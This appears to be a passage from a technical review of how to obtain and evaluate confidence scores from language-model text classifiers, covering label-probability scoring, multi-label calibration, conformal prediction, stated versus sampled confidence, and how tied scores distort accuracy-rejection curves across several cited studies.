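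As in the labour example, a constant score can be well calibrated but of little use. A confidence equal to the model's accuracy on each dataset would have an ECE of zero and an average Brier score of at most 0.723 × 0.277 = 0.200, slightly better than the scale's 0.202 and better than every other average in the table. Estimating that accuracy requires labelled data, which the evaluator could instead use to correct the label scores while keeping most of their better ranking. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling to do this but did not test it.

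Replacing each label with a letter needs only one decoding step and ranked answers about as well as scoring the full label, but it lowered accuracy by three to six points. The model then has to match each letter to one of up to 151 labels, and some models are biased toward particular letters.

Restricting the answer to permitted labels can also reduce accuracy. Some models would otherwise have started with "Answer:" or a bullet point, and the tree made them choose among label tokens to which they gave very low probability. For Llama 3.2 1B on Banking77, the restriction changed 1.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 11.6% from right to wrong. For most larger models, both figures were below 0.2% with plain-text answers.

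The best open models were competitive with Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for every label. Qwen 3.5 9B with Google's length normalisation had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with Jev's 0.801, but its accuracy was lower, at 75.0% compared with 78.8%.

These results do not show whether the scores for the other labels are any good. Full-label scoring gives 76 more scores for every Banking77 query, but the study's measures (accuracy, AUROC for correctness and top-label ECE) use only the top label and its score. A wrong answer would do less harm if the right label usually came second with a sensible score, but we can't tell from these measures whether it did.

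### When the answer comes without a confidence score

Cook and Song include a baseline that gives the chosen label a confidence of 1 and all others 0. It has an accuracy of 0.723, an AUROC of 0.500, and an ECE and Brier score of 0.277 each. Only the accuracy is informative, because AUROC must be 0.5 when every answer has the same confidence, and ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate when that confidence is 1.

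These zeros are better justified than the similar zeros assumed in a multi-label evaluation, because if exactly one label is right and the evaluator puts all the confidence in one label, the others must get zero. They also don't affect these results, because the measures ignore them. Pooling all 77 labels of a task with the same error rate would lower the Brier score to 2 × 0.277/77 = 0.007, since each wrong answer produces only two errors.

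Cook and Song also count a missing or unreadable confidence as 100%. If the software cannot read the answer itself, the answer also counts as wrong and gets the maximum squared error of 1. This is harsher than ConfidenceBench's rule, which treats a refusal as a guess with 25% confidence. The rule has little effect when such failures are rare. Gemma 4 E2B produced unreadable output in 0.22% of cases, which would add at most 0.0022 to its Brier score. For a model that failed on one answer in ten, the rule could add 0.10, which could outweigh the other differences between models.

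### Relying on the text the model generated

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) used only the probability of the generated text. They tested 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters on eight intent datasets, with no examples in the prompt. The models could write anything, and software checked whether the output matched the correct label.

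That design limited the calibration analysis to one dataset. If a model writes "the customer wants to activate a card", the probability of that sentence is not the model's confidence in the label "activate_my_card". Ganesh and colleagues therefore measured calibration on 500 requests from MASSIVE, a voice-assistant dataset with 60 short labels that models usually reproduce correctly. They excluded Banking77 and CLINC150 from this analysis, two of the datasets on which Cook and Song could measure confidence by scoring the permitted labels.

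On MASSIVE, the highest ECE among the 41 models was 0.768. Among models with an accuracy above 50%, the lowest was 0.066, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training a model to follow instructions had no consistent effect on ECE, raising it in five of eight pairs of models and lowering it in three.

Ganesh and colleagues warn that their confidence scores depend on label length and that an inaccurate model can get a low ECE if its confidence is always low. Free text also splits probability between different wordings again. In the film-review example, "very positive" has a probability of 0.45 as generated text but 0.51 as a share of the permitted labels. If the model is overconfident, the lower number may look better calibrated only because some of the probability went to tokens such as "Answer".

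### Why these scores do not carry over to several labels

All the tree-based scores add up to 1 across the labels, which is right when exactly one label applies. When several apply, a higher score for one label leaves less probability for the others, as it does at a single generation step.

*Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (Örnbratt, 2025) illustrates the problem geometrically. Three scores that add up to 1 lie on a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while three independent scores can lie anywhere in a cube. A text with the first two labels belongs at (1, 1, 0), a corner of the cube that is not on the triangle. The closest point on the triangle is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

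The loss can be large. The article about the dockworkers' strike has three of five topics, so the best possible scores that add up to 1 are 0.33 for each correct topic. The Brier score is then

$$\frac{3 \times (1 - \tfrac13)^2 + 2 \times 0^2}{5} = 0.27$$

Giving every topic 0.5, without reading the article, would score 0.25.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each topic avoids this problem. Multiplying every score by the average number of topics would not, because the number of topics varies by article. Some scores would rise above 1 and others would stay too low.

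### One yes-or-no question per label

Kumar asked such questions with LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two masked-diffusion models. These models learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a text rather than always predicting the next one. For each label, the prompt contains the document, the question "Does this document express" followed by the label, and a single masked answer. The score for label $i$ is

$$u_i = \ln p(\text{yes}) - \ln p(\text{no}), \qquad \hat p_i = \sigma(u_i / T)$$

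At temperature $T = 1$, $\hat p_i$ is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Every label gets a score, the scores need not add up to 1, and the order of the labels cannot affect them.

Putting all the questions in one prompt failed with these models. When Kumar listed all the labels and masked all the answers at once, LLaDA output yes for the first label on 99.4% of the GoEmotions comments and on every Reuters article. Reordering the labels moved the error to whichever label came first. Separate prompts raised macro F1 on Reuters from 10.9 to 38.2. The one-prompt format had worked for *MoVa*'s moral foundations, but there the model generated its answers one at a time, with the earlier ones as input.

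A complete set of scores can be poorly calibrated. Kumar puts the typical ECE before tuning at 0.4 to 0.7, which is extremely high for tasks in which most labels do not apply. GoEmotions comments in this test have an average of 1.8 of the 28 labels, or 6.4%, so scoring every label as zero would give a pooled ECE of 0.064. The model's scores still contained enough information to reach a macro F1 of 22.4 on the same data after tuning.

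The tuning used 200 labelled examples to choose a temperature between 0.5 and 2 and a threshold for assigning labels. This corrects the decisions more than the probabilities. Suppose a label rarely applies, but the model typically gives it a $u_i$ of 1, which is a probability of 0.73. A temperature of 2 lowers this only to 0.62, because dividing a positive $u_i$ by a positive temperature always leaves the probability above 0.5. Subtracting 4 from $u_i$ would lower it to 0.05. A threshold of 0.8 would correctly leave the label out, but the reported probability would still be far too high. Good F1 after tuning is therefore not evidence that the scores are calibrated.

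The wording of the question can matter as much as the model. With the instruction-tuned LLaDA, asking whether a Reuters article "expresses" a topic gave a micro F1 of 60.6, while asking whether it was the article's main topic gave 80.5 (78.1 on average over three choices of tuning examples). The probability of "yes" refers to the question in the prompt, so it can estimate the annotators' decision only if that question matches the rule they followed.

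### Shortlists bring back the assumed zero

Asking about each label separately takes one run per label. To reduce the number of runs on a collection of European laws with 100 labels, Kumar asked only about the 32 labels whose descriptions were most similar to the document. The model did not score the other 68, which counted as negative, so the evaluation again contained assumed zeros.

These zeros were particularly poor guesses. The shortlists contained only 31.2% of the correct labels, while 32 labels picked at random from 100 would contain 32% on average. The average document has 5.3 correct labels, about 3.6 of which were among the 68 excluded labels. The miss rate $m$ among excluded labels was therefore about 5.4%, almost the same as the base rate of 5.3%, so a label's absence from the shortlist was no evidence that it did not apply. Even perfect answers to all 32 questions could not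 have raised micro F1 above about 47%.

An evaluator can measure a shortlist's recall before running the language model, because recall depends only on the documents and their labels. If recall is low, the shortlist saves time by omitting labels that the evaluation was supposed to score.

### Guaranteeing an error rate for each label

Conformal prediction can produce a reliable list of possible labels without calibrated probabilities. It uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that limits how often the list misses a correct label. *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) applied it separately to each label on Wikipedia comments with several kinds of toxicity.

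For the labour label, an evaluator would set aside $n$ articles that annotators marked as labour news and record how unusual each score is, using $\alpha_i = 1 - p_i$. For a new article with value $\alpha$, the test is

$$\frac{\lvert\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}\rvert + 1}{n + 1} > \epsilon$$

If the inequality holds, "labour" stays on the list. With 99 labour articles and an allowed error rate $\epsilon$ of 10%, at least ten of them must score no higher than the new article for the label to stay, so the evaluator can use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. If the new article is also labour news and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the test wrongly removes the label at most 10% of the time.

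The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, because the test uses only their order. Even scores with an ECE of 0.7 would work, although a poor ranking would produce long lists of labels. However, the method needs informative scores for omitted labels. If the evaluator uses the 50 labour articles from the earlier example and enters zero for the 20 that the model missed, the left side of the test is 21/51 = 0.41 for any new article without the label. Because 0.41 is above an allowed error rate of 10%, "labour" would stay on the list for every article. Entering the miss rate instead of zero would change nothing, because the omitted cases would still be tied.

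Örnbratt's thesis on the same method uses a fine-tuned BERT classifier with a separate sigmoid output for each label, which avoids this problem. Its lists contained all the correct labels about as often as intended over a wide range of error rates.

Rare labels are harder, because the average guarantee above can fail badly with an unlucky choice of calibration cases. To guard against this, Örnbratt adds a margin to the error rate:

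$$E = \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2h}}$$

Here $h$ is the number of calibration cases with the label, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, set to 5%. In one version of the experiment, only 62 calibration comments contained a threat, which makes the margin 15.5%. No threshold could then guarantee missing fewer than 15.5% of threats. Reducing the margin to 5% would take about 600 such comments.

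The guarantee also limits only missed labels, so a list of every label would satisfy it. At an error rate of 1%, the version with less training data sometimes returned all seven labels, including both "toxic" and "non-toxic". At higher error rates, some lists were empty. Every comment in this dataset has at least one label because Örnbratt added "non-toxic" to the original six. An empty list is therefore always wrong, and the comment can go to a human reviewer. In a task where a text may have no labels, an empty list could be correct.

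## Stated and sampled confidence when probabilities are unavailable

An evaluator who gets only text from a model has to use stated or sampled confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared both approaches with token probabilities in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*.

They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four tasks with one right label per text. Two use film reviews, which are either positive or negative in SST-2 and fall into five classes in SST-5. The others are the topics of Yahoo questions and the relevance of Amazon products to a search. The study compared five sources of confidence:

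- **Stated confidence:** the model writes a label and a number from 0 to 100.
- **Two guesses:** the model writes its two best guesses with a probability for each, and the higher one counts.
- **Sampled confidence:** the model answers four times at temperature 1, and the score is the share of answers with the most common label.
- **Averaged stated confidence:** the model states its confidence in four separate answers, and the score is the mean.
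- **Token probability:** the score is the probability of the written label, from a prompt that does not mention confidence. For labels with several tokens, the study averages the log-probabilities.

The interface for Claude did not return token probabilities, so the last method covers only Qwen3.

### Most answers get the same few numbers

On the 872 reviews in SST-2, Qwen3's stated confidence took only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It was 95% for more than half of the reviews. Averaged over the four datasets, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen3's answers and 96% of Claude's. Letting the models reason first barely changed this. A scale from 0 to 9 made the scores even coarser.

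With so few confidence values, an evaluator has few thresholds to choose from. Suppose the evaluator wants 98% accuracy on SST-2 and sends the least confident answers to a human. Sending 23.6% of the answers leaves the rest 97.9% accurate. At the next threshold, the evaluator must also send about 140 tied answers, which raises the share sent to 39.7% and the accuracy of the rest to 98.7%.

Randomly rejecting only part of that group would keep more answers. The percentages imply about 14 errors among the 666 answers left at the first threshold and 7 among the 526 left at the second. Randomly rejecting 23 of the 140 tied answers should therefore be enough to reach an expected accuracy of 98%, with about 26% of all answers rejected.

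### How ties distort the accuracy-rejection curve

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the evaluator rejects more of the least confident ones. If $A(r)$ is the accuracy after rejecting a share $r$, the area under the curve is

$$\text{AUARC} = \int_0^1 A(r)\,dr$$

By convention, $A(1)$ is 1, although no answers remain. When many answers are tied, the curve has only a few real points, and the area depends on how the software connects them. Linear interpolation draws a straight line to the next point, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the evaluator can reject the next group.

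Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times each. For 80 questions all four answers agree, and 56 of those agreed answers are right. For the other 20 the answers disagree, and the majority answer is right for 9. Accuracy is 65% with nothing rejected and 70% after rejecting the 20 questions with disagreement. The only other point on the accuracy-rejection curve is where every question is rejected and accuracy is set to 100% by convention.

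$$\text{Stepwise: } 0.2(0.65) + 0.8(0.70) = 0.69$$

$$\text{Linear: } 0.2\left(\tfrac{0.65+0.70}{2}\right) + 0.8\left(\tfrac{0.70+1}{2}\right) = 0.815$$

Almost all of the difference comes from the last segment. The straight line implies that accuracy rises steadily as the evaluator rejects more of the 80 tied answers, but the scores can't be used to tell which of those answers are wrong. Rejecting tied answers at random would give an area of about 0.694, so stepwise interpolation is slightly too strict but much closer than the straight line.

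The real results for Qwen3 look very similar. Ranks are in brackets.

| Source of confidence | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled, four answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Stated | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Averaged stated, four answers | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Sampled confidence drops from first to last, while token probability, which has almost no ties, does not change. Claude's sampled confidence also fell from first to last among four methods. Linear interpolation can even give a high AUARC to a confidence score that contains no information. Random confidence had an AUARC of 0.652, roughly the model's accuracy. If every answer had the same confidence, linear interpolation would give an AUARC of (0.652 + 1)/2 = 0.826, higher than that of any method in the table.

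Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation. They inspected the code of several earlier studies and found that these often used scikit-learn's general `auc` function, which connects points with straight lines. AUARCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treated ties the same way.

### Weighting the digits of a stated number

When an interface does return token probabilities, an evaluator can use them to break ties between stated numbers. If the model writes "95", it may also have given some probability to 8 as the first digit or 0 as the second. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with an expected value:

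$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_i=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_{i+1}=d)$$

Here $x_i$ is the tens digit and $x_{i+1}$ the units digit. Suppose the probabilities are 0.80 for 9, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7 in the first position, and 0.90 for 5 and 0.10 for 0 in the second. The first sum is 72 + 12 + 3.5 = 87.5 and the second is 4.5, so the score is 92 instead of 95.

The formula is an approximation because the second set of probabilities applies only after the written 9. The probabilities for the units digit might be different after an 8. Getting those probabilities would take another run for each other possible tens digit. In this example, the score can be off by at most 1.8 points, because the other tens digits have a total probability of 0.20 and a units digit can differ by at most 9. The number 100 needs separate treatment, since the formula would count its first digit as 10.

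| Source of confidence, Qwen3-32B | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |
| Sampled, four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Stated, with weighted digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Averaged stated, four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |

AUROC here is for correctness, and cost is the number of input and output tokens relative to asking for the label alone. Weighting the digits increased the number of distinct values on SST-2 from 8 to 630, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE barely changed. Stepwise AUARC rose more, from 0.713 to 0.736, the highest value for Qwen3 without reasoning. With weighting, reaching 98% accuracy on SST-2 required rejecting 28.1% of the answers, no better than the 26% expected from breaking the ties at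 random. That comparison depends on a few errors, but random tie-breaking would be a useful baseline for the other datasets too.

Asking for two guesses needs no token probabilities and had the best AUROC and ECE. It was also best on both measures for Claude, with an AUROC of 0.710 and an ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.691 and 0.184 for plain stated confidence. A likely reason is that the model has to consider an alternative before the evaluator uses its stated confidence.

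Random confidence had a lower ECE than every method except two guesses, so the ECE column does not show which scores are useful. Its values may also not be comparable with those in other studies. With ten equal-width bins, uniformly random scores should have an ECE of at least 0.25 whatever the model's accuracy, so the reported 0.223 suggests that ECE was calculated differently.

### Asking for a number for every label

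In a multi-label task, stated confidence usually covers only the emitted labels. The evaluator can get confidence for the others by asking for the probability that each label in the set applies. For the article about the dockworkers' strike, this means asking five questions instead of two, or writing one prompt that asks for five numbers. The difference is larger for a long label set. The table assumes 1,000 articles, 103 topics and an average of 3.5 emitted topics per article.

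| Design | Follow-up prompts | Stated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One question per emitted label | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| One question per label | 103,000 | 103,000 |
| One prompt for all labels | 1,000 | 103,000 |
| One question per emitted label and for five random omitted labels | 8,500 | 8,500 |

The last design is enough to measure calibration or Brier score over all the labels. Each article has 99.5 omitted labels on average, so each of the five sampled ones gets a weight of about 20. An editor looking for missed topics would need a score for every label on every article, which this design doesn't provide.

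Asking for all the numbers at once uses less compute than asking for each separately, but the numbers can influence each other. The prompt should say that several labels may apply and that the numbers need not add up to 100. If they still add up to 100 on every article, the model is probably dividing one total among the labels, which makes the scores too low when several labels apply.

Zeros that the model itself states also need care. If it writes 0% for sport, it may have rounded down from 0.3%, but log loss would still be infinite if sport applied. Asking for more than one estimate could reduce such extreme answers. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was before and after they received new information. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1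 percentage points. The statements had no known true probabilities, so this does not show that the less extreme numbers were better calibrated.

### Likelihoods for seven brain regions

Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, gave eight models 1,269 short descriptions of epileptic seizures and asked them to state how likely each of seven brain regions was to be where the seizure started. A region counted as correct if the patient had no more seizures after surgeons removed it, and some descriptions had more than one correct region.

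The researchers tested five kinds of prompt. The simplest contained only the task, and others added worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning or did both. For the fifth, the model answered five times, and the researchers kept the answer whose seven numbers were closest to the medians.

Calibration, measured by Brier score, varied widely between models with the simplest prompt. It improved for all of them with the more elaborate prompts. The best results came from giving examples with an epilepsy specialist's reasoning and from choosing among five answers. GPT-4 was the best-calibrated model, even with the simplest prompt. Its F1 with that prompt was 52.3%, compared with 48.8% and 46.8% for two clinicians and 38.2% for always choosing the most common region.

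The calibration results are hard to compare with other Brier scores. Dani and colleagues define the score using one probability per description, which they describe as the likelihood of the true region. If the outcome for that region is always coded as 1, the likelihoods of the six other regions do not affect the score, and a model could get a perfect score by giving every region 100%. A Brier score over all 8,883 description-region pairs would penalise a model for doing so.

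Some zeros in the study are also assumed, because the software entered 0% when a model returned no number for a region or an unclear value such as "None". This can inflate the study's separate measure of confidence, which is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the seven likelihoods. Entropy is high when the likelihoods are spread out and low when they are concentrated. If a model gave the temporal lobe 60% and divided the other 40% equally among the other six regions, its confidence would be 0.29. If it wrote only the 60% and the software filled in six zeros, the formula would give 0.84. Requesting every number therefore solves the problem only if the software checks for missing numbers and repeats the request when it finds one.

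### What it means when a label never appears

Each sampling run covers all the labels, however many there are. Ten runs for each of 1,000 articles take 10,000 prompts, far fewer than the 103,000 needed to ask about each label separately. But a label that appears in none of the runs gets a score of 0, much as it would if unreported probabilities were assumed to be zero.

If the model has a chance $p$ of writing a label in each run, the chance that the label is missing from $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

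$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without the label | 95% upper limit on the chance of writing it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A label that never appeared in four runs could still have a 50% chance of appearing in the next one, and after ten runs it could still have a 25% chance. These limits apply only to independent runs with the same prompt and temperature. Ten identical answers at temperature 0 count as one run, and a low temperature makes unlikely labels rarer than at temperature 1.

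A smoothed estimate avoids exact zeros by combining the count with a typical rate for the label:

$$\hat p = \frac{k + wb}{n + w}$$

Here $k$ is the number of runs with the label, $b$ is the share of runs in which the model writes it across other articles, and $w$ is the weight of that rate, measured in runs. Suppose the model writes "labour" in 4% of runs on other articles, and the evaluator gives this rate the weight of five runs. If the label is missing from all ten runs on a new article, the estimate is

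$$\frac{0 + 5 \times 0.04}{10 + 5} = 0.013$$

If the label appears in three of the ten runs, the estimate is 3.2/15 = 0.21. The evaluator should choose the weight using separate data.

A simpler rule adds one run with the label and one without, which gives 1/12 = 0.083 for a label that never appeared. That is far too high for rare labels. Entering 0.083 instead of zero for the 960 omitted cases in the first labour example would raise the ECE from 0.028 to 0.068. Neither rule breaks ties between articles on which the label never appeared.

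### A label can appear often and still be wrong

Sampling estimates how often the model writes a label, not how often the label is correct. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a sampled confidence of 1, however many samples are drawn. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) documents this for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. On 28% of the questions, the model gave the same wrong answer in every sample for every person who ran the experiment. Some of this agreement came from a preference for particular answer positions rather than from the content, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of the questions.

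Sampled confidence can also be too low. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that models answered more accurately when a question had more correct answers, but most measures of confidence fell, including agreement between samples. If three answers are right and a model picks each a third of the time, it is always right, but its sampled confidence is only 0.33. A multi-label prompt lets the model list all three, but it may still end the list early. The label "Agriculture" could then appear in only three of ten runs on articles where it nearly always applies.

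An evaluator can correct for both problems with labelled articles. With ten runs, each label is written between 0 and 10 times, so the evaluator can measure how often labels with each count are correct. Suppose labels written in all ten runs are correct 85% of the time, those written in three runs 40% of the time, and those never written 1.5% of the time. The scores would be 0.85, 0.40 and 0.015 instead of 1, 0.3 and 0. Smoothing alone cannot provide the 0.015 score, because it only improves the estimate of how often the model writes the label.

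### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

For Qwen3-32B, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did (AUROC 0.661 versus 0.623). Other studies found the opposite. Cook and Song, for example, scored every permitted label with the same model and got 0.703 for stated confidence and 0.772 for label probabilities.

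Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for all nine models.

| Study | Models | Stated confidence, AUROC | Probability, AUROC | Probability rescaled over all labels? |
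|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.623 | no |
| Cook and Song | Qwen3-32B | 0.703 | 0.772 | yes |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | nine models | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.87 | no |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. On stepwise AUARC, token probability beat plain stated confidence in the first study as well, by 0.723 to 0.713. AUROC counts ties as half, while stepwise AUARC gives no credit for a threshold that falls within a tied group. AUARC also depends on accuracy, which may have differed because the two kinds of confidence came from different prompts.

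The first two rows both come from studies that used Qwen3-32B, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference between them. Stated confidence differed by only 0.04, while probability differed by 0.15, so the difference probably comes mainly from how the studies calculated the probabilities or from the tasks.

Rescaling over all labels is a plausible cause. Suppose a model assigns one review probabilities of 0.60 for "positive", 0.35 for the capitalized "Positive" and 0.05 for "negative", and assigns another review 0.60 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative". The raw probability of the written label is 0.60 for both reviews. Rescaling over the two permitted labels gives 0.92 for the first and 0.60 for the second, which separates the clear case from the doubtful one.

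But the medical study shows that token probabilities can beat stated confidence without rescaling. Rescaling could still be the cause in the first study, because it may matter much less for answer letters, which leave little room for alternative wordings, than for written labels.

Averaging the log-probabilities of several tokens could also have lowered the first study's result. In Cook and Song's results for Qwen3-32B, averaging left the AUROC at 0.772 in plain text but lowered it from 0.780 to 0.709 in JSON. The first study used plain text, so averaging is a less likely explanation, although that study's labels and prompts were different from Cook and Song's.

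In the first study, the gap between stated confidence and token probability widened when the model reasoned before answering. The AUROC of Qwen3's token probability fell to 0.529, barely better than chance, while that of its stated confidence stayed at 0.659. This fits the earlier point that a final label can become nearly certain once the model has settled on it in its reasoning. That effect cannot explain the main results, which came from runs without reasoning.

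The tasks are another possible cause. The two studies of Qwen3-32B have only one dataset in common, SST-5, and their published AUROCs are averages over all their datasets. Token probability may work worse for judging whether a product matches a search than for choosing among 77 types of banking request. Henning and colleagues compared calibration rather than ranking on news topics, and found that neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better.

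Calibration can also favor a different method than ranking does. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness, and counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to the human one. For the four open models, ECE was 0.18 to 0.23 for token probability and 0.43 to 0.54 for stated confidence. Repeated sampling was worse calibrated than stated confidence for seven of eight models.

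After Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped correction to labelled examples, stated confidence had a lower Brier score than token probability for three of the four open models. Much of token probability's original advantage therefore came from the scale of the scores, which labelled examples can correct. The comparison is not exact, because asking for confidence also changed some of the ratings.

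None of the studies isolates the effect of rescaling, averaging, prompt or task on the same answers. A small experiment could do so with SST-5, which both Qwen3-32B studies used. The model would write a label and then its confidence, while the evaluator saved the probabilities of all five labels. The evaluator could then calculate raw, averaged and rescaled scores from those probabilities and compare each with the stated confidence. Repeating this on the Amazon and banking datasets would show how much the results depend on the task.
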